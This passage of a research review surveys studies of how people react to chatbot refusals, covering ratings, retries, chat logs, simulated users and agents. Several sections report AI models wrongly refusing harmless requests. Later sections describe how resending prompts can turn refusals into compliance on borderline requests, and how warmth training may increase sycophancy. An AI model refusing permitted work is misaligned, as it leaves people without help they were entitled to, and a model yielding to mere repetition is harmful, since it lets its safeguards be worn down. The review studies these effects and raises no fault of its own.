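The earliest of these results comes from *As an AI language model, I cannot*, which compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on things a model is unable to do and one on things its rules forbid. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the factual, diverting and opinionated styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

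Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added a partial answer to the comparison and varied the user's motive. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated replies to eight questions, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every question looked harmless and came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking how to make fire without matches, for example, might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. The chatbot either answered in full or used one of four strategies:

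- A direct refusal said something like "I can't answer that" and stopped.
- An explained refusal added a reason.
- A redirection declined and offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without the specifics, and didn't mention that anything was missing.

The table shows how much each strategy changed the average rating compared with a full answer, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

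| Strategy | Frustration | Hurt or distress | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | +2.85 | +1.58 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Explained refusal | +2.31 | +1.20 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | +2.27 | +1.10 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | +0.26 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Participants again rated curt refusals worst, but giving a reason or an alternative removed only about a fifth of the extra frustration, while partial compliance removed about 60%. Most of the annoyance seems to come from not getting the answer, and the survey specifically asked participants to consider whether they felt blocked, disappointed or annoyed at not getting what they requested. Participants also rated their hurt or distress at how the chatbot handled the request, which is probably closer to insult. A direct refusal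 raised this rating much less than it raised frustration, and giving a reason removed about a quarter of that rise.

Partial compliance may get better ratings partly because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies and told it to make the partially compliant ones vague and leave out any statement of refusal. Participants judged these only 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.18 points for direct refusals, and rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. Each participant saw only one such reply. The interviewee in Tang and colleagues' study who called redirections "camouflaged" said that they can feel gentler to newcomers but make it harder for regular users to tell what is happening. A partial answer that openly stated what it left out, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, might therefore score lower at first,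 but its ratings might fall less over time.

The questions were also so mild that there was often no good reason to refuse them. One was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and almost anyone would be irritated to get "I can't answer that" in reply. The ratings are therefore a good guide to how people feel when a chatbot wrongly refuses a reasonable question, but less so for justified refusals, such as refusing to forge a doctor's note.

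The participant's motive had almost no overall effect on frustration or satisfaction. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, motive scored 0.000 for both, while how well the reply matched the participant's expectations scored 0.39 for frustration and 0.73 for satisfaction. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of expectations, since people who dislike a reply will often also say that it wasn't what they expected.

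Zheng and colleagues also report that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with an innocent one, but their analysis can't show this. Their regression included the motive, the type of reply, and whether the reply suited the motive (an answer for innocent users, a refusal for malicious ones). The first two determine the third, so the regression could not separate their effects. Adding the effects together avoids this problem, and the totals lean the other way. Compared with innocent users who got a full answer, frustration after a direct refusal was 3.27 points higher for innocent users and 2.78 points higher for malicious users. After partial compliance, it was 1.30 and 1.26 points higher.

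Users with innocent intentions seem to have minded a flat refusal slightly more than those with harmful ones, as we would expect if people resent a chatbot that misjudges their intentions. But all the participants were playing roles, and someone pretending to destroy evidence has little at stake.

### When explanations stop helping

An explanation that softens one refusal may not soften the fourth. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this by having 599 people each ask an AI system 18 general-knowledge questions. Of five groups of participants, one always got an answer, two got two refusals each, and two got four. Within each pair, one group read only "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words, and the other also read a reason.

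Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still poor. When refusals were frequent, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers made half of the answers false, and participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

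Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. But the explanations may have stopped helping because they began to look like stock phrases. The system gave only two reasons: it couldn't find enough relevant information, or it had found conflicting information. People who got two refusals read each reason once, while people who got four read each twice. If repetition was the problem, a reason specific to each question might still help even when refusals are common.

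Apologies may have a similar limit. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes experiments in which a system kept making errors. Neither apologies nor the other repairs tested fully restored trust.

The refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment concerned missing knowledge, not forbidden requests. None of them accused the user, and someone who knew a reliable source could sensibly mention it and ask again. The experiment shows that giving a reason can help when a model lacks an answer, but it didn't test whether a reason also helps when a model refuses a forbidden request, such as forging a doctor's note.

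Participants in the study also estimated how confident the AI was in each reply, which is close to rating how negotiable a refusal seemed. Giving reasons can evidently make a refusal more satisfying, but it did not reliably make refusals seem more confident. This is only a hint about how people hear a refusal based on policy, because confidence about not knowing an answer is different from firmness about withholding one.

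### Refusals beside a rival answer

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied people's own requests, whereas researchers chose the questions in both experiments. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where users type a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to identify refusals in 49,938 of these comparisons and to separate ethical refusals, which cite concerns such as safety or legality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation.

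When users compared replies from two models, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

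This fits the earlier suggestion that people resent moral reasons more than practical ones, but resentment may not explain the whole gap. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price and the other invents a figure, the user may well prefer the honest reply. But when one model refuses to write a rude joke and the other writes it, the refusal would probably lose however kindly the model worded it, because the user already has the joke. In ordinary use, people see a refusal without a rival answer beside it, so these win rates probably exaggerate how much they dislike it.

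Among ethical refusals, those that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and those that were one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt won 1.6 points more often. For technical refusals, closeness in meaning added 2.5 points and length made no clear difference. Pasch recommends replacing formulas such as "I am sorry I cannot help with that" with replies that engage with the request and give reasons or alternatives. This advice agrees with the experiments, but length is a crude measure. A refusal can be long because it contains an explanation, sympathy or a lecture, and the analysis does not distinguish between them.

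Ratings also depended on the request. An automated moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, won 7% and lost 55%. Among flagged prompts, refusals won most often (15% to 17% of comparisons) when the tool had flagged hate speech or illegal activity, and least often (5%) when it had flagged sexual or violent content. Some of these categories are small (41 hateful prompts and 42 sexual ones), so their exact order is uncertain.

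Users seem to tolerate a refusal better when they can see a reason for it. For many of the unflagged prompts, answering may be the best way to reduce frustration.

### Apology and sympathy by themselves

These findings don't show that softer wording would make users rate refusals more highly, because the studies mostly varied reasons, alternatives and the amount of help. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o not to start several replies with the same phrase, such as "I'm sorry", but did not otherwise control apologies. Nahar and colleagues' standard refusal contained no apology in any group. Pasch leaves tone, politeness and hedging to future research. Their effects would be hard to isolate in observational data anyway, because chatbots' apologies often come with moral comment, as Zappavigna found.

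The closest study of apology tested apologies for mistakes rather than refusals. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people watched a chatbot make an error with a fictional user called Alice, then chose between two apologies. The researchers varied only the apology and kept the correction the same. A rote apology was "I'm sorry", an explanatory one described how the error happened, and an empathic one focused on regret and the harm done.

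People generally preferred the explanatory apology. In one scenario, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. There, people preferred the empathic apology. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a citation. Sympathy may therefore help most when users have a reason to feel slighted, as they might when a chatbot misreads an innocent request. But every version apologised, so the study can't show whether an apology is better than none. Alice also got a corrected answer each time, whereas someone whose request is refused may get no help.

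Warmth seems most likely to matter to people in distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that a sudden scripted refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has been confiding in a chatbot, and calls for more compassionate wording. It cites a complaint about having to "fight with AI to get empathy". Such a user may want sympathy more than an answer to the original request, so a warm refusal could remove one reason to keep trying. The paper presents such complaints as evidence of harm and doesn't test whether warmer wording changes what people do.

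A warm refusal that users like can also sound negotiable. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred the way the companion app Replika declined some topics: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." She found this more positive than a hard refusal, and it attributes the limit to the app instead of blaming her. It also suggests that the app may be able to discuss the topic later. A developer who chose wording by user ratings could easily pick this reply and give people a reason to ask again.

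### Why ratings don't predict retries

Users may give a higher rating to a reply that leads them to retry than to one that makes them stop. In the earlier example of partial help, a retry was worthwhile only if p was above 0.5. A user who is pleased with a vague partial answer, but assumes the chatbot left out the details by accident, might put p at 0.6 and ask again. Another user resents a curt refusal, which makes r 1, but thinks it is final and puts p at 0.05. With V at 10, their total is 1.5, less than the effort of 2, so they stop.

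If Zheng and colleagues' participants acted on their lower willingness to use the chatbot again, curt wording would reduce retries by driving users away, which few developers would want. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated users' preferences from the same kind of paired comparisons that Pasch used. They argue that refusals can affect both which model people use and whether they make risky requests. They estimate that strict moderation of proprietary models helps weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

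A low rating for one refusal doesn't necessarily lower users' opinion of the whole product. Nahar and colleagues' participants gave individual refusals very low scores, but all five groups rated the system overall about the same. People who strongly disliked uncertainty were an exception, and preferred the system that never refused.

Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. Tang and colleagues showed users and mental health professionals examples of refusals and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how harmful or helpful each would be. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07, just above neutral, for the long term. The interviewee who had thought "how dare you?" when ChatGPT refused him later said that it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help, so a survey immediately after the refusal would have recorded only his anger.

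These studies did not analyse the user's next message, so they did not measure retries. Zheng and colleagues used replies written in advance, as did Nahar and colleagues, so participants could rate each reply but had no chance to rephrase or argue. Li and colleagues list attempts to negotiate among the effects of refusal style that user studies still need to test. Pasch had about 7,500 conversations that continued beyond the first reply, but excluded them because follow-up messages might contain jailbreaks or added context. This made users' preferences easier to interpret but removed the data in which retries could appear.

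## What users do on the turn after a refusal

People often send a chatbot a second message whatever its first reply was, so a message that follows a refusal may have little to do with how the chatbot refused. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students. The students sent at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of the conversations, with a rate of 80% for coding and 31% for brainstorming. If 60% of users sent another message after a refusal, that would be no higher than the overall rate for this group.

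The students' notes or ratings pointed to a failure in 30% of the conversations with a follow-up, compared with 12% of those without one. Failed conversations contained about six user messages on average, and successful ones about three. But only one of the 45 failures involved a refusal or capability limit, in which a student wanted a solution inside Google Docs that ChatGPT couldn't provide. Far more often, ChatGPT misunderstood the request or kept producing something unusable. The students chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers asked them to leave out sensitive ones, so the pilot probably missed most refusals of forbidden requests.

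*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from WildChat and LMSYS, two public sets of real conversations, and found that people generally gave feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals. However, users can also retry without commenting on the refusal, for example by pasting the same request again.

### Edited prompts in chat logs

Retries are hard to identify in chat logs, for example among the prompts of people who use ChatGPT to write fiction. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 story prompts from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. About 44% of the prompts were explicit, so ChatGPT presumably refused many of them.

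The researchers linked prompts with heavily overlapping wording and found 24,291 families of edited prompts. Users changed the plot, renamed characters, moved a story from one fictional universe to another, or altered the wording without changing the story. People also make these changes when ChatGPT is writing the story without refusing, so an edited prompt after a refusal could be a way around the refusal or simply the next idea. This method would miss a refused prompt that a user rewrote from scratch, because the two versions would share too little wording.

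Users may also retry in a different conversation from the one containing the refusal. Of the prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues linked to an earlier version, 94.2% came from a different conversation. The share for retries after a refusal may be lower, because that figure covers edits of every kind and the researchers deliberately left out requests within a chat such as "make it about a cat". Still, a rephrased request works just as well in a new chat, whereas "Please, I'm begging you" makes sense only below the refusal it answers. A study of only the next message in the same chat would therefore probably capture most of the pleading but miss much of the rephrasing.

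The refusals in WildChat may also vary little in tone. The dataset covers models from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini. One of them, GPT-4o, nearly always apologised and gave no reason when it refused the harmful prompts in Li and colleagues' August 2026 taxonomy.

### Students who rephrased and students who left

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, followed people for longer. They paid 36 undergraduates for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, and sorted the messages into 42 types. One type, "stated limitations", made up about 7% of the labelled turns. In these, ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, such as browse the web or give a personal opinion.

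Two students responded very differently. One asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about why "you" are qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building. ChatGPT said that, as an AI language model, it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how they could answer the question themselves and got an outline, then a sample answer. The other student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, and it replied that it couldn't see images. The student wrote "dumbass" and left.

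ChatGPT stated a plain limit in both replies, but only the first student had another way to ask. That version of ChatGPT couldn't see the pages however the request was worded, so the second student's p, the chance that a retry would work, was close to zero. The second student resisted with an insult but did not retry, so a developer would find this student by searching the logs for angry messages but not by counting repeated requests.

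Ammari and colleagues also modelled later use, and their two models seem to disagree. In the first, students who met one standard deviation more stated limitations than usual in one week sent about 12 fewer messages the next week, with the other types of message held constant. In the second, stated limitations were associated with staying longer (hazard ratio 0.03).

A hazard ratio compares how quickly people reach an event, here stopping their use of ChatGPT. For each week, the statistical model compares the students who stop with those who continue. A ratio of 1 means a behaviour goes with no change in the risk of stopping, and a ratio of 0.5 means each extra unit of the behaviour goes with half the risk. If a student otherwise had a 10% chance of stopping in a given week, one extra unit would go with a chance of about 5% at a ratio of 0.5, or about 0.3% at a ratio of 0.03.

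An effect that large is hard to believe. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students who adapted their prompts stayed, while those who left account for the drop in the next week's messages. But all seven behaviours they list as significant in this model, including contradictory answers from ChatGPT and help with job applications, had ratios between 0.01 and 0.03. The model had 23 predictors and only 36 students. Each student's record also ended when they donated it, whether or not they kept using ChatGPT. Students who started earlier would have longer records and more chances to run into a limit, so the ratio may largely reflect when students opened their accounts. The drop in the next week's messages is more believable, though a passing deadline could also cause it.

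In the same analysis, ChatGPT's apologies predicted heavier use the following week more strongly than any kind of task did. These apologies were for mistakes, which ChatGPT usually corrected, so the result is not good evidence for warm refusals. In one case, a student pointed out that ChatGPT had miscounted how many of four statements were true, and it apologised and gave the right number. When it apologised repeatedly without fixing a student's code, the student kept complaining. A warm refusal is closer to the second case, because the user gets an apology but still doesn't have what they asked for.

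### Repeat offences against voice assistants

Before ChatGPT, several teams varied a bot's wording and recorded what people did next, but those people were insulting the bot rather than making requests that it refused. Much of this work used bots from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built bots to chat with the public through Alexa devices.

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes one such bot, which answered offensive remarks by either politely avoiding the subject or asking the user why they had said that. The team measured the re-offence rate, the chance that the user would say something else offensive in the same conversation. Adding the user's name to the polite reply lowered the rate, but adding it to the question raised it. The team guessed that people who hear their name in such a question feel they have to defend themselves, which prolongs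 the argument.

A larger experiment on an Alexa Prize bot, published in 2021, tested four kinds of reply on real users: avoiding the subject, asking why, responding with empathy, and hitting back. It also tested adding the user's name or a redirect to a new topic. The researchers recorded whether the user offended again, after how many turns, and how long the conversation lasted. Empathetic replies did better than both plain avoidance and hitting back. Redirects and names nearly always helped. The re-offence ratio was 92% with the usual avoidance reply of commercial assistants and 43% with the best strategy.

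This is the largest effect of wording on later behaviour in any of the research described here, and it seems to favour warmth. However, the best strategy changed the subject as well as the tone. A redirect gives a bored user something else to talk about, and it might work just as well if delivered coldly. It would do much less for someone with a real request, who still needs the doctor's note after the bot has changed the subject.

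A reply could also lower the re-offence rate just by driving people away, since a user who switches off the speaker can't offend again. The 2021 researchers could check for this because they also recorded conversation length. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), an overview of chatbot safety, cautions against judging replies by re-offence rates alone. The same problem would affect any count of retries after a refusal.

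A 2020 laboratory experiment examined emotions that might explain these results. The researchers assigned participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice agents. One agent avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy, and one retaliated. Participants reported feeling less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent. However, they had been told to be abusive, and the researchers measured their feelings rather than further abuse.

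Guilt is also a poor basis for predicting what users do after a refused request. It might well stop someone from insulting a bot again, because they know they behaved badly. But someone who asks for help with an ordinary task has done nothing to feel guilty about, and an empathetic refusal won't change that.

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked crowd workers to rate how appropriate various replies to abuse were, and "polite refusal" scored well with all groups. But the raters only read the exchanges, and an abusive user may ignore a reply that they rated highly.

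### Distressed users and blocked writers

Interviews can cover what chat logs miss, such as what people do after they stop typing. Tang and colleagues asked users of chatbots for mental health support what they did after a refusal, and the users described little bargaining with the chatbot. One man said that when ChatGPT shuts him down, he takes it as a sign that he is getting too worked up, and starts to feel better. Another user decided that "it's just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Gemini.

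A user who was reassured, one who felt abandoned, and one who turned to a competitor would all look the same in a log, as a refusal with no retry after it. A therapist in the study described a worse possibility, that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A company that reduced retries among such users might therefore be making them give up on getting help, while the lower retry rate would look like an improvement.

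A refusal can also change what people are willing to say later. The interviewee who preferred blunt refusals because they were easy to identify said she could tell from them that something she had said was "tripping the system". Knowing this would help her reword the message or avoid the subject from then on. One of the professionals described a similar effect in her work with clients. When she has to report that a client is at risk of suicide, the client may decide to tell her nothing in future. She can often rebuild the trust, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

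Some users wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. The man who said a single drink now tired him out suggested that it could tell him how it had understood his message and ask whether that was right. His next message would then have been a clarification, and he might have had no refusal to argue with.

Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tried something similar as part of a study of tone. They asked 22 creative writers to each bring three harmless requests from their own work, such as finishing a scene or turning notes into an outline. A chatbot built on GPT-4o refused every request in five tones: standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and critical. In the critical tone, it told one writer, "I'm not here to spoon-feed your narrative laziness". In a sixth version, the chatbot first asked why the writer wanted help, then refused anyway. Each writer read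 at least 18 refusals.

The writers disagreed about which tone was best, largely because they wanted different things from an AI. Those who saw it as a tool preferred directness and found encouragement unnecessary. Those who wanted a collaborator liked warmth and found the personal criticism too harsh. A few liked the criticism, and one said it made them want to "take up the challenge" of doing the work themselves. Some found that the question asked beforehand helped them think about why they were using AI, while others couldn't put their reasons into words.

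If warmth makes some users give up and others press on, the two effects could cancel out, and the average retry rate in a test would be the same for warm and curt refusals.

Qin and colleagues measured something close to the wish to retry. They counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to reflect on their use of AI instead of wanting to ignore the refusal or get around it, for example by using another system. But the writers were commenting on refusals that the researchers had told them to expect, and the researchers did not record what the writers would have typed next. GPT-4o also generated each refusal separately, so the five tones differed in their arguments and length as well as their warmth.

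### Simulated users who always escalate

Researchers can generate thousands of users' next messages by having a language model play the user. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, did this to test how chatbots handle people who are upset, hostile or defending something they shouldn't have done. They drew 298 character profiles from existing dialogues about ethical problems, then had a model play these characters in long conversations with five chatbots, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama.

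Researchers have identified a failure called "refusal looping", in which the chatbot keeps giving the same refusal. In one example, a user asks why they should care, since the shop has insurance. The assistant replies that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. When the user argues that nobody is getting hurt, the assistant repeats its sentence word for word. A reader could easily conclude from this that identical refusals make people angrier.

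The simulation can't support that conclusion, because the researchers scripted the user's anger. They chose the user's attitude by dividing the current turn number by the total number of turns. In a ten-turn conversation, the user brings up the problem with mild detachment on turn 1, passes judgement and starts to shrug off responsibility by turn 3, expresses blame or frustration on turn 5, and challenges the assistant directly on turn 7. The model playing the user could see the assistant's earlier replies, so they influenced what it wrote, but the schedule would still have included a challenge on turn 7 if every reply had been kind and useful.

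Deng and colleagues introduced the schedule of attitudes because their early simulations looked unrealistic, with some simulated users becoming hostile immediately and others never reacting. The schedule is a sensible way to put every chatbot under the same pressure and see which ones start repeating themselves. It can't show how many real people would escalate, or whether a different refusal would have calmed them. None of the scheduled attitudes allows the user to accept the answer and leave, as several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did.

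A simulation in which the user's mood depended on the assistant's wording would be better, but it would still show only a language model's predictions of how people react. If the model had learned from its training text that curt replies make people angry, its simulated users would get angry at them, whether or not real users do.

### AI agents and a search tool that refuses

Sometimes the requester is an AI. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied AI agents that answer questions by sending queries to a search tool. The study removed the relevant Wikipedia articles from the tool's index, so no search could find the answer and the agent's best response was "unknown". It then varied what the tool returned. The table shows how often the agents answered "unknown", averaged over the three models that generally heeded the tool's refusals (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B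 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

| What the search tool returned | Agent gave up (%) |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant results, as usual | 24.4 |
| The same results with a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5 |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7 |
| The code, the explanation and advice on what to do next | 92.5 |

The soft warning barely changed what the agents did, but it wasn't a refusal, because the tool still returned its results along with the warning. The comparison shows that agents pay little attention to a caveat when they have results to work with. Whether they would also ignore a gently worded refusal that gave them nothing remains untested here.

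The last three rows are a fairer test of wording, because the tool withheld its results in all three. Explaining the refusal helped a little. Advice helped more, particularly for Haiku on one of the two question sets, where it raised the share of questions the agent gave up on from 34% to 70%. The advice was to consider a different query, or to answer "unknown" if the search results couldn't answer the question, so the agent was told both that the search had failed and that it could stop.

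Chandradevan and colleagues also counted the agents' searches, up to a limit of eight. Every search after the first refusal was a retry that could not succeed. These are the averages for HotpotQA, the second set, whose questions require the agent to connect more than one fact.

| Agent | Usual results | Explained refusal | Explained refusal with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 4.12 | 1.69 |
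| Qwen3-32B | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 6.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.13 | 5.07 | 5.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.29 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Search-R1 | 3.52 | 5.18 | 4.53 |

Qwen3-8B searched three times as often after an explained refusal as it did with the usual results. The advice removed most of the increase, even though it mentioned trying a different query. For most of the other agents, the advice made little difference to the number of searches. On the other set of questions, Qwen3-8B searched only about once per question, whatever the tool returned. The wording of a refusal can therefore have a large effect on retries, but in this experiment it did so for one small model on one kind of question.

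The refusals had little effect on the newest models in the experiment. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave up on 1.4% of questions with the usual results and 3.2% after an explained refusal, because they answered from memory instead. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work, raised the figure to 17.3%, so the source of the instruction had more effect on these models than the wording of the tool's refusal.

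We can learn very little about people from these results. The experiment leaves out r, the satisfaction of resisting, because a search agent has no pride to hurt. The tool also reported that it had found nothing, whereas an assistant that refuses to forge a doctor's note could write one. The advice is the part most worth trying with human users. For example, "I can't write this note, but your surgery can give you one if you were seen there" tells an honest user how to get what they need without asking the assistant again.

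### The missing link between wording and retries

No published study of chat logs seems to link the style of a refusal to the user's next message. Satisfaction studies end with a rating, and Li and colleagues did not test whether users try to negotiate.

WildChat contains both refusals and the prompts that came after them, so a researcher could label each refusal as warm, hedged or curt and compare what users did next. But the wording might not explain any difference, because it varies with the topic of the request. In Li and colleagues' sample, refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most apologetic and sympathetic, and people in distress may plead more whatever the assistant says to them.

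Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant refuses 100 distressed users and 100 others, and apologises to 80 of the distressed users and 20 of the others. Suppose also that 40% of distressed users and 10% of the others plead after a refusal, whether or not it includes an apology. Of the 100 users who got an apology, 34 would plead (32 distressed and 2 others). Of the 100 who didn't, 16 would (8 of each). Pleading would be about twice as common after an apology, even though the apologies had no effect.

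Comparing only refusals of similar requests would remove some of this error, but two people can type the same words in very different states of mind. The researcher would also need to track users across chats, since many second attempts may happen in new ones, and would still miss attempts made with another company's assistant.

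## Whether asking again works

Suppose an assistant apologises when it refuses but gives in to one retry in four. Users who take the apology as a sign that a retry might work are then right, and deleting "I'm sorry" wouldn't stop them for long. Some would give up at first because the new wording sounds final. Others would ask again and find that a quarter of their retries still succeed. Their p, the estimated chance that a retry will work, would climb back towards 0.25, and they would learn to retry after the curt reply as they had after the apology.

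The reverse should happen with an apologetic assistant that never gives in, because its regular users would learn from failed attempts to ignore the apology. Wording should therefore matter most to people who have met few refusals, and past results should matter more to everyone else. Most people may well have met few refusals.

Some retries should succeed, such as those that clear up a misreading, and they teach users that supplying missing information helps. But when an assistant gives in to the same request repeated, or to a plea that adds no information, the user learns to repeat or plead.

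### Intermittent reward

Behaviour that was rewarded only sometimes tends to last longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Someone may give up on a normally reliable coffee machine after losing two coins, while a slot machine player keeps going because losing is normal.

Occasional successes have to raise p, the user's estimate of the chance that a retry will work, before they give the user a reason to keep asking. Suppose a user starts with p at 0.02 and gives that guess as much weight as ten attempts. The note is worth 10 and another message takes an effort of 0.5, so a retry is worthwhile only if p is above 0.05. The user is annoyed enough to keep asking anyway, and two of the next ten retries work. Their estimate rises to 0.11 (2.2 successes in 20 attempts), so they now have a reason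 to retry even when they aren't annoyed. The calculation is the same whether the eight failures all came with an apology or all with a blunt no.

Now suppose the company fixes the model so that no retry works. One user's retries used to work 90% of the time and another's 20% of the time. Both users start out 90% sure that nothing has changed, and both revise that belief after each failure.

| Failed retries since the fix | p for the user who used to succeed 90% of the time | p for the user who used to succeed 20% of the time |
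|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 0.000 | 0.048 |

The first user stops after three failures and the second after fifteen. Three failures in a row are strong evidence of a change for someone who nearly always succeeded, but someone who usually failed would often see such a run anyway. Real users won't do this arithmetic, and the effect may have other causes, but the example shows that persisting after a fix can be reasonable.

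A company might see little change in the number of retries for some time after making a model's refusals consistent. If it judged the fix by the first week's retries, it could wrongly conclude that consistency doesn't help. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect in chatbot users.

### Refusals that change by chance

Sending a chatbot the same prompt again can turn a refusal into help, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 replies to each under different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and partial or full help in others.

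Those figures count a prompt as mixed if even one run out of 20 differed, so they are not the success rate of a retry. Some of the differences also came from the AI judge that labelled the replies. A stricter measure counted a prompt as unstable only if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, and 7% to 12% of prompts met it. Most of these were requests where the right response might reasonably be unclear. About 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

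Large commercial models vary too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that 1.9% to 15.0% of refused prompts outside the most harmful group got mixed answers when asked again. An earlier refusal in the same chat made most models less likely to comply.

This evidence suggests that repeating a request sometimes works if it is borderline, but seldom if it is plainly dangerous. Users with borderline requests are therefore the most likely to be rewarded intermittently for asking again, and many of them will have done nothing wrong.

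If models apologised or hedged more in these borderline cases, soft wording would be a sign that they might give way. Larsen sorted replies by decision and did not compare their tone. Li and colleagues recorded tone in detail, but their main sample had only one reply from each model to each prompt, so it can't show which refusals would have changed on another try. We still don't know whether a chatbot's apology predicts that it will give way.

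### What people expect after a refusal

People seem too pessimistic about asking for help again from someone who has already refused. Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, had 19 Stanford students each approach 15 strangers on campus. The students asked every stranger to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. Beforehand, they predicted that 18% of those who refused the questionnaire would agree to post the letter, but 43% did. Their forecast for the questionnaire was almost exactly right (34% predicted, 33% actual), so they weren't pessimistic about strangers in general.

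An error of that size could change what someone does. In the earlier example, where asking again took an effort of 2, it was worthwhile only if p was above 0.20. A person who believes p is 0.18 gives up, even though the true chance is more than double the 0.20 they need.

Further experiments by Newark and colleagues suggest why. In one, some people recalled refusing a favour and others recalled being refused one, then both groups were asked about a second favour of similar size. The refusers rated the discomfort of saying no again at 4.2 out of 7, while those who had been refused guessed 2.7. In another experiment, people who imagined being turned down concluded that the other person was unhelpful by nature and based their forecast on that.

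The second favour was always different from the first, so the second requests were not retries. Posting the letter was also easy, since the strangers were already walking towards the post office, which was at most 50 yards out of their way. In the earlier example of the museum and zoo trips, the two requests were much more alike, and almost nobody who refused the first agreed to the second. Newark and colleagues suggest that asking repeatedly for nearly the same thing may seem rude, which would make it easier to refuse.

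A chatbot presumably feels no awkwardness about refusing twice, so there is no reason to expect the 43% to carry over, though the pessimism might. A user who takes one refusal as proof that the assistant is rigid will stop early, even when the assistant has misread a harmless question. If they later discover by accident that a second attempt works, their p could jump, because their earlier estimate was far too low.

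Newark and colleagues leave open whether people would predict more accurately if the refuser expressed regret or gave a reason. Their result complicates the case against warm refusals, because an apology might encourage people who were too discouraged to begin with. Between people, asking again after "I'm so sorry" could sometimes be a better-informed choice than giving up.

### Whether warm models give in more

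Training a model to sound kinder might also make it more compliant, in which case a warm tone would be a real sign that the model is more likely to yield. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a related idea on five models. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

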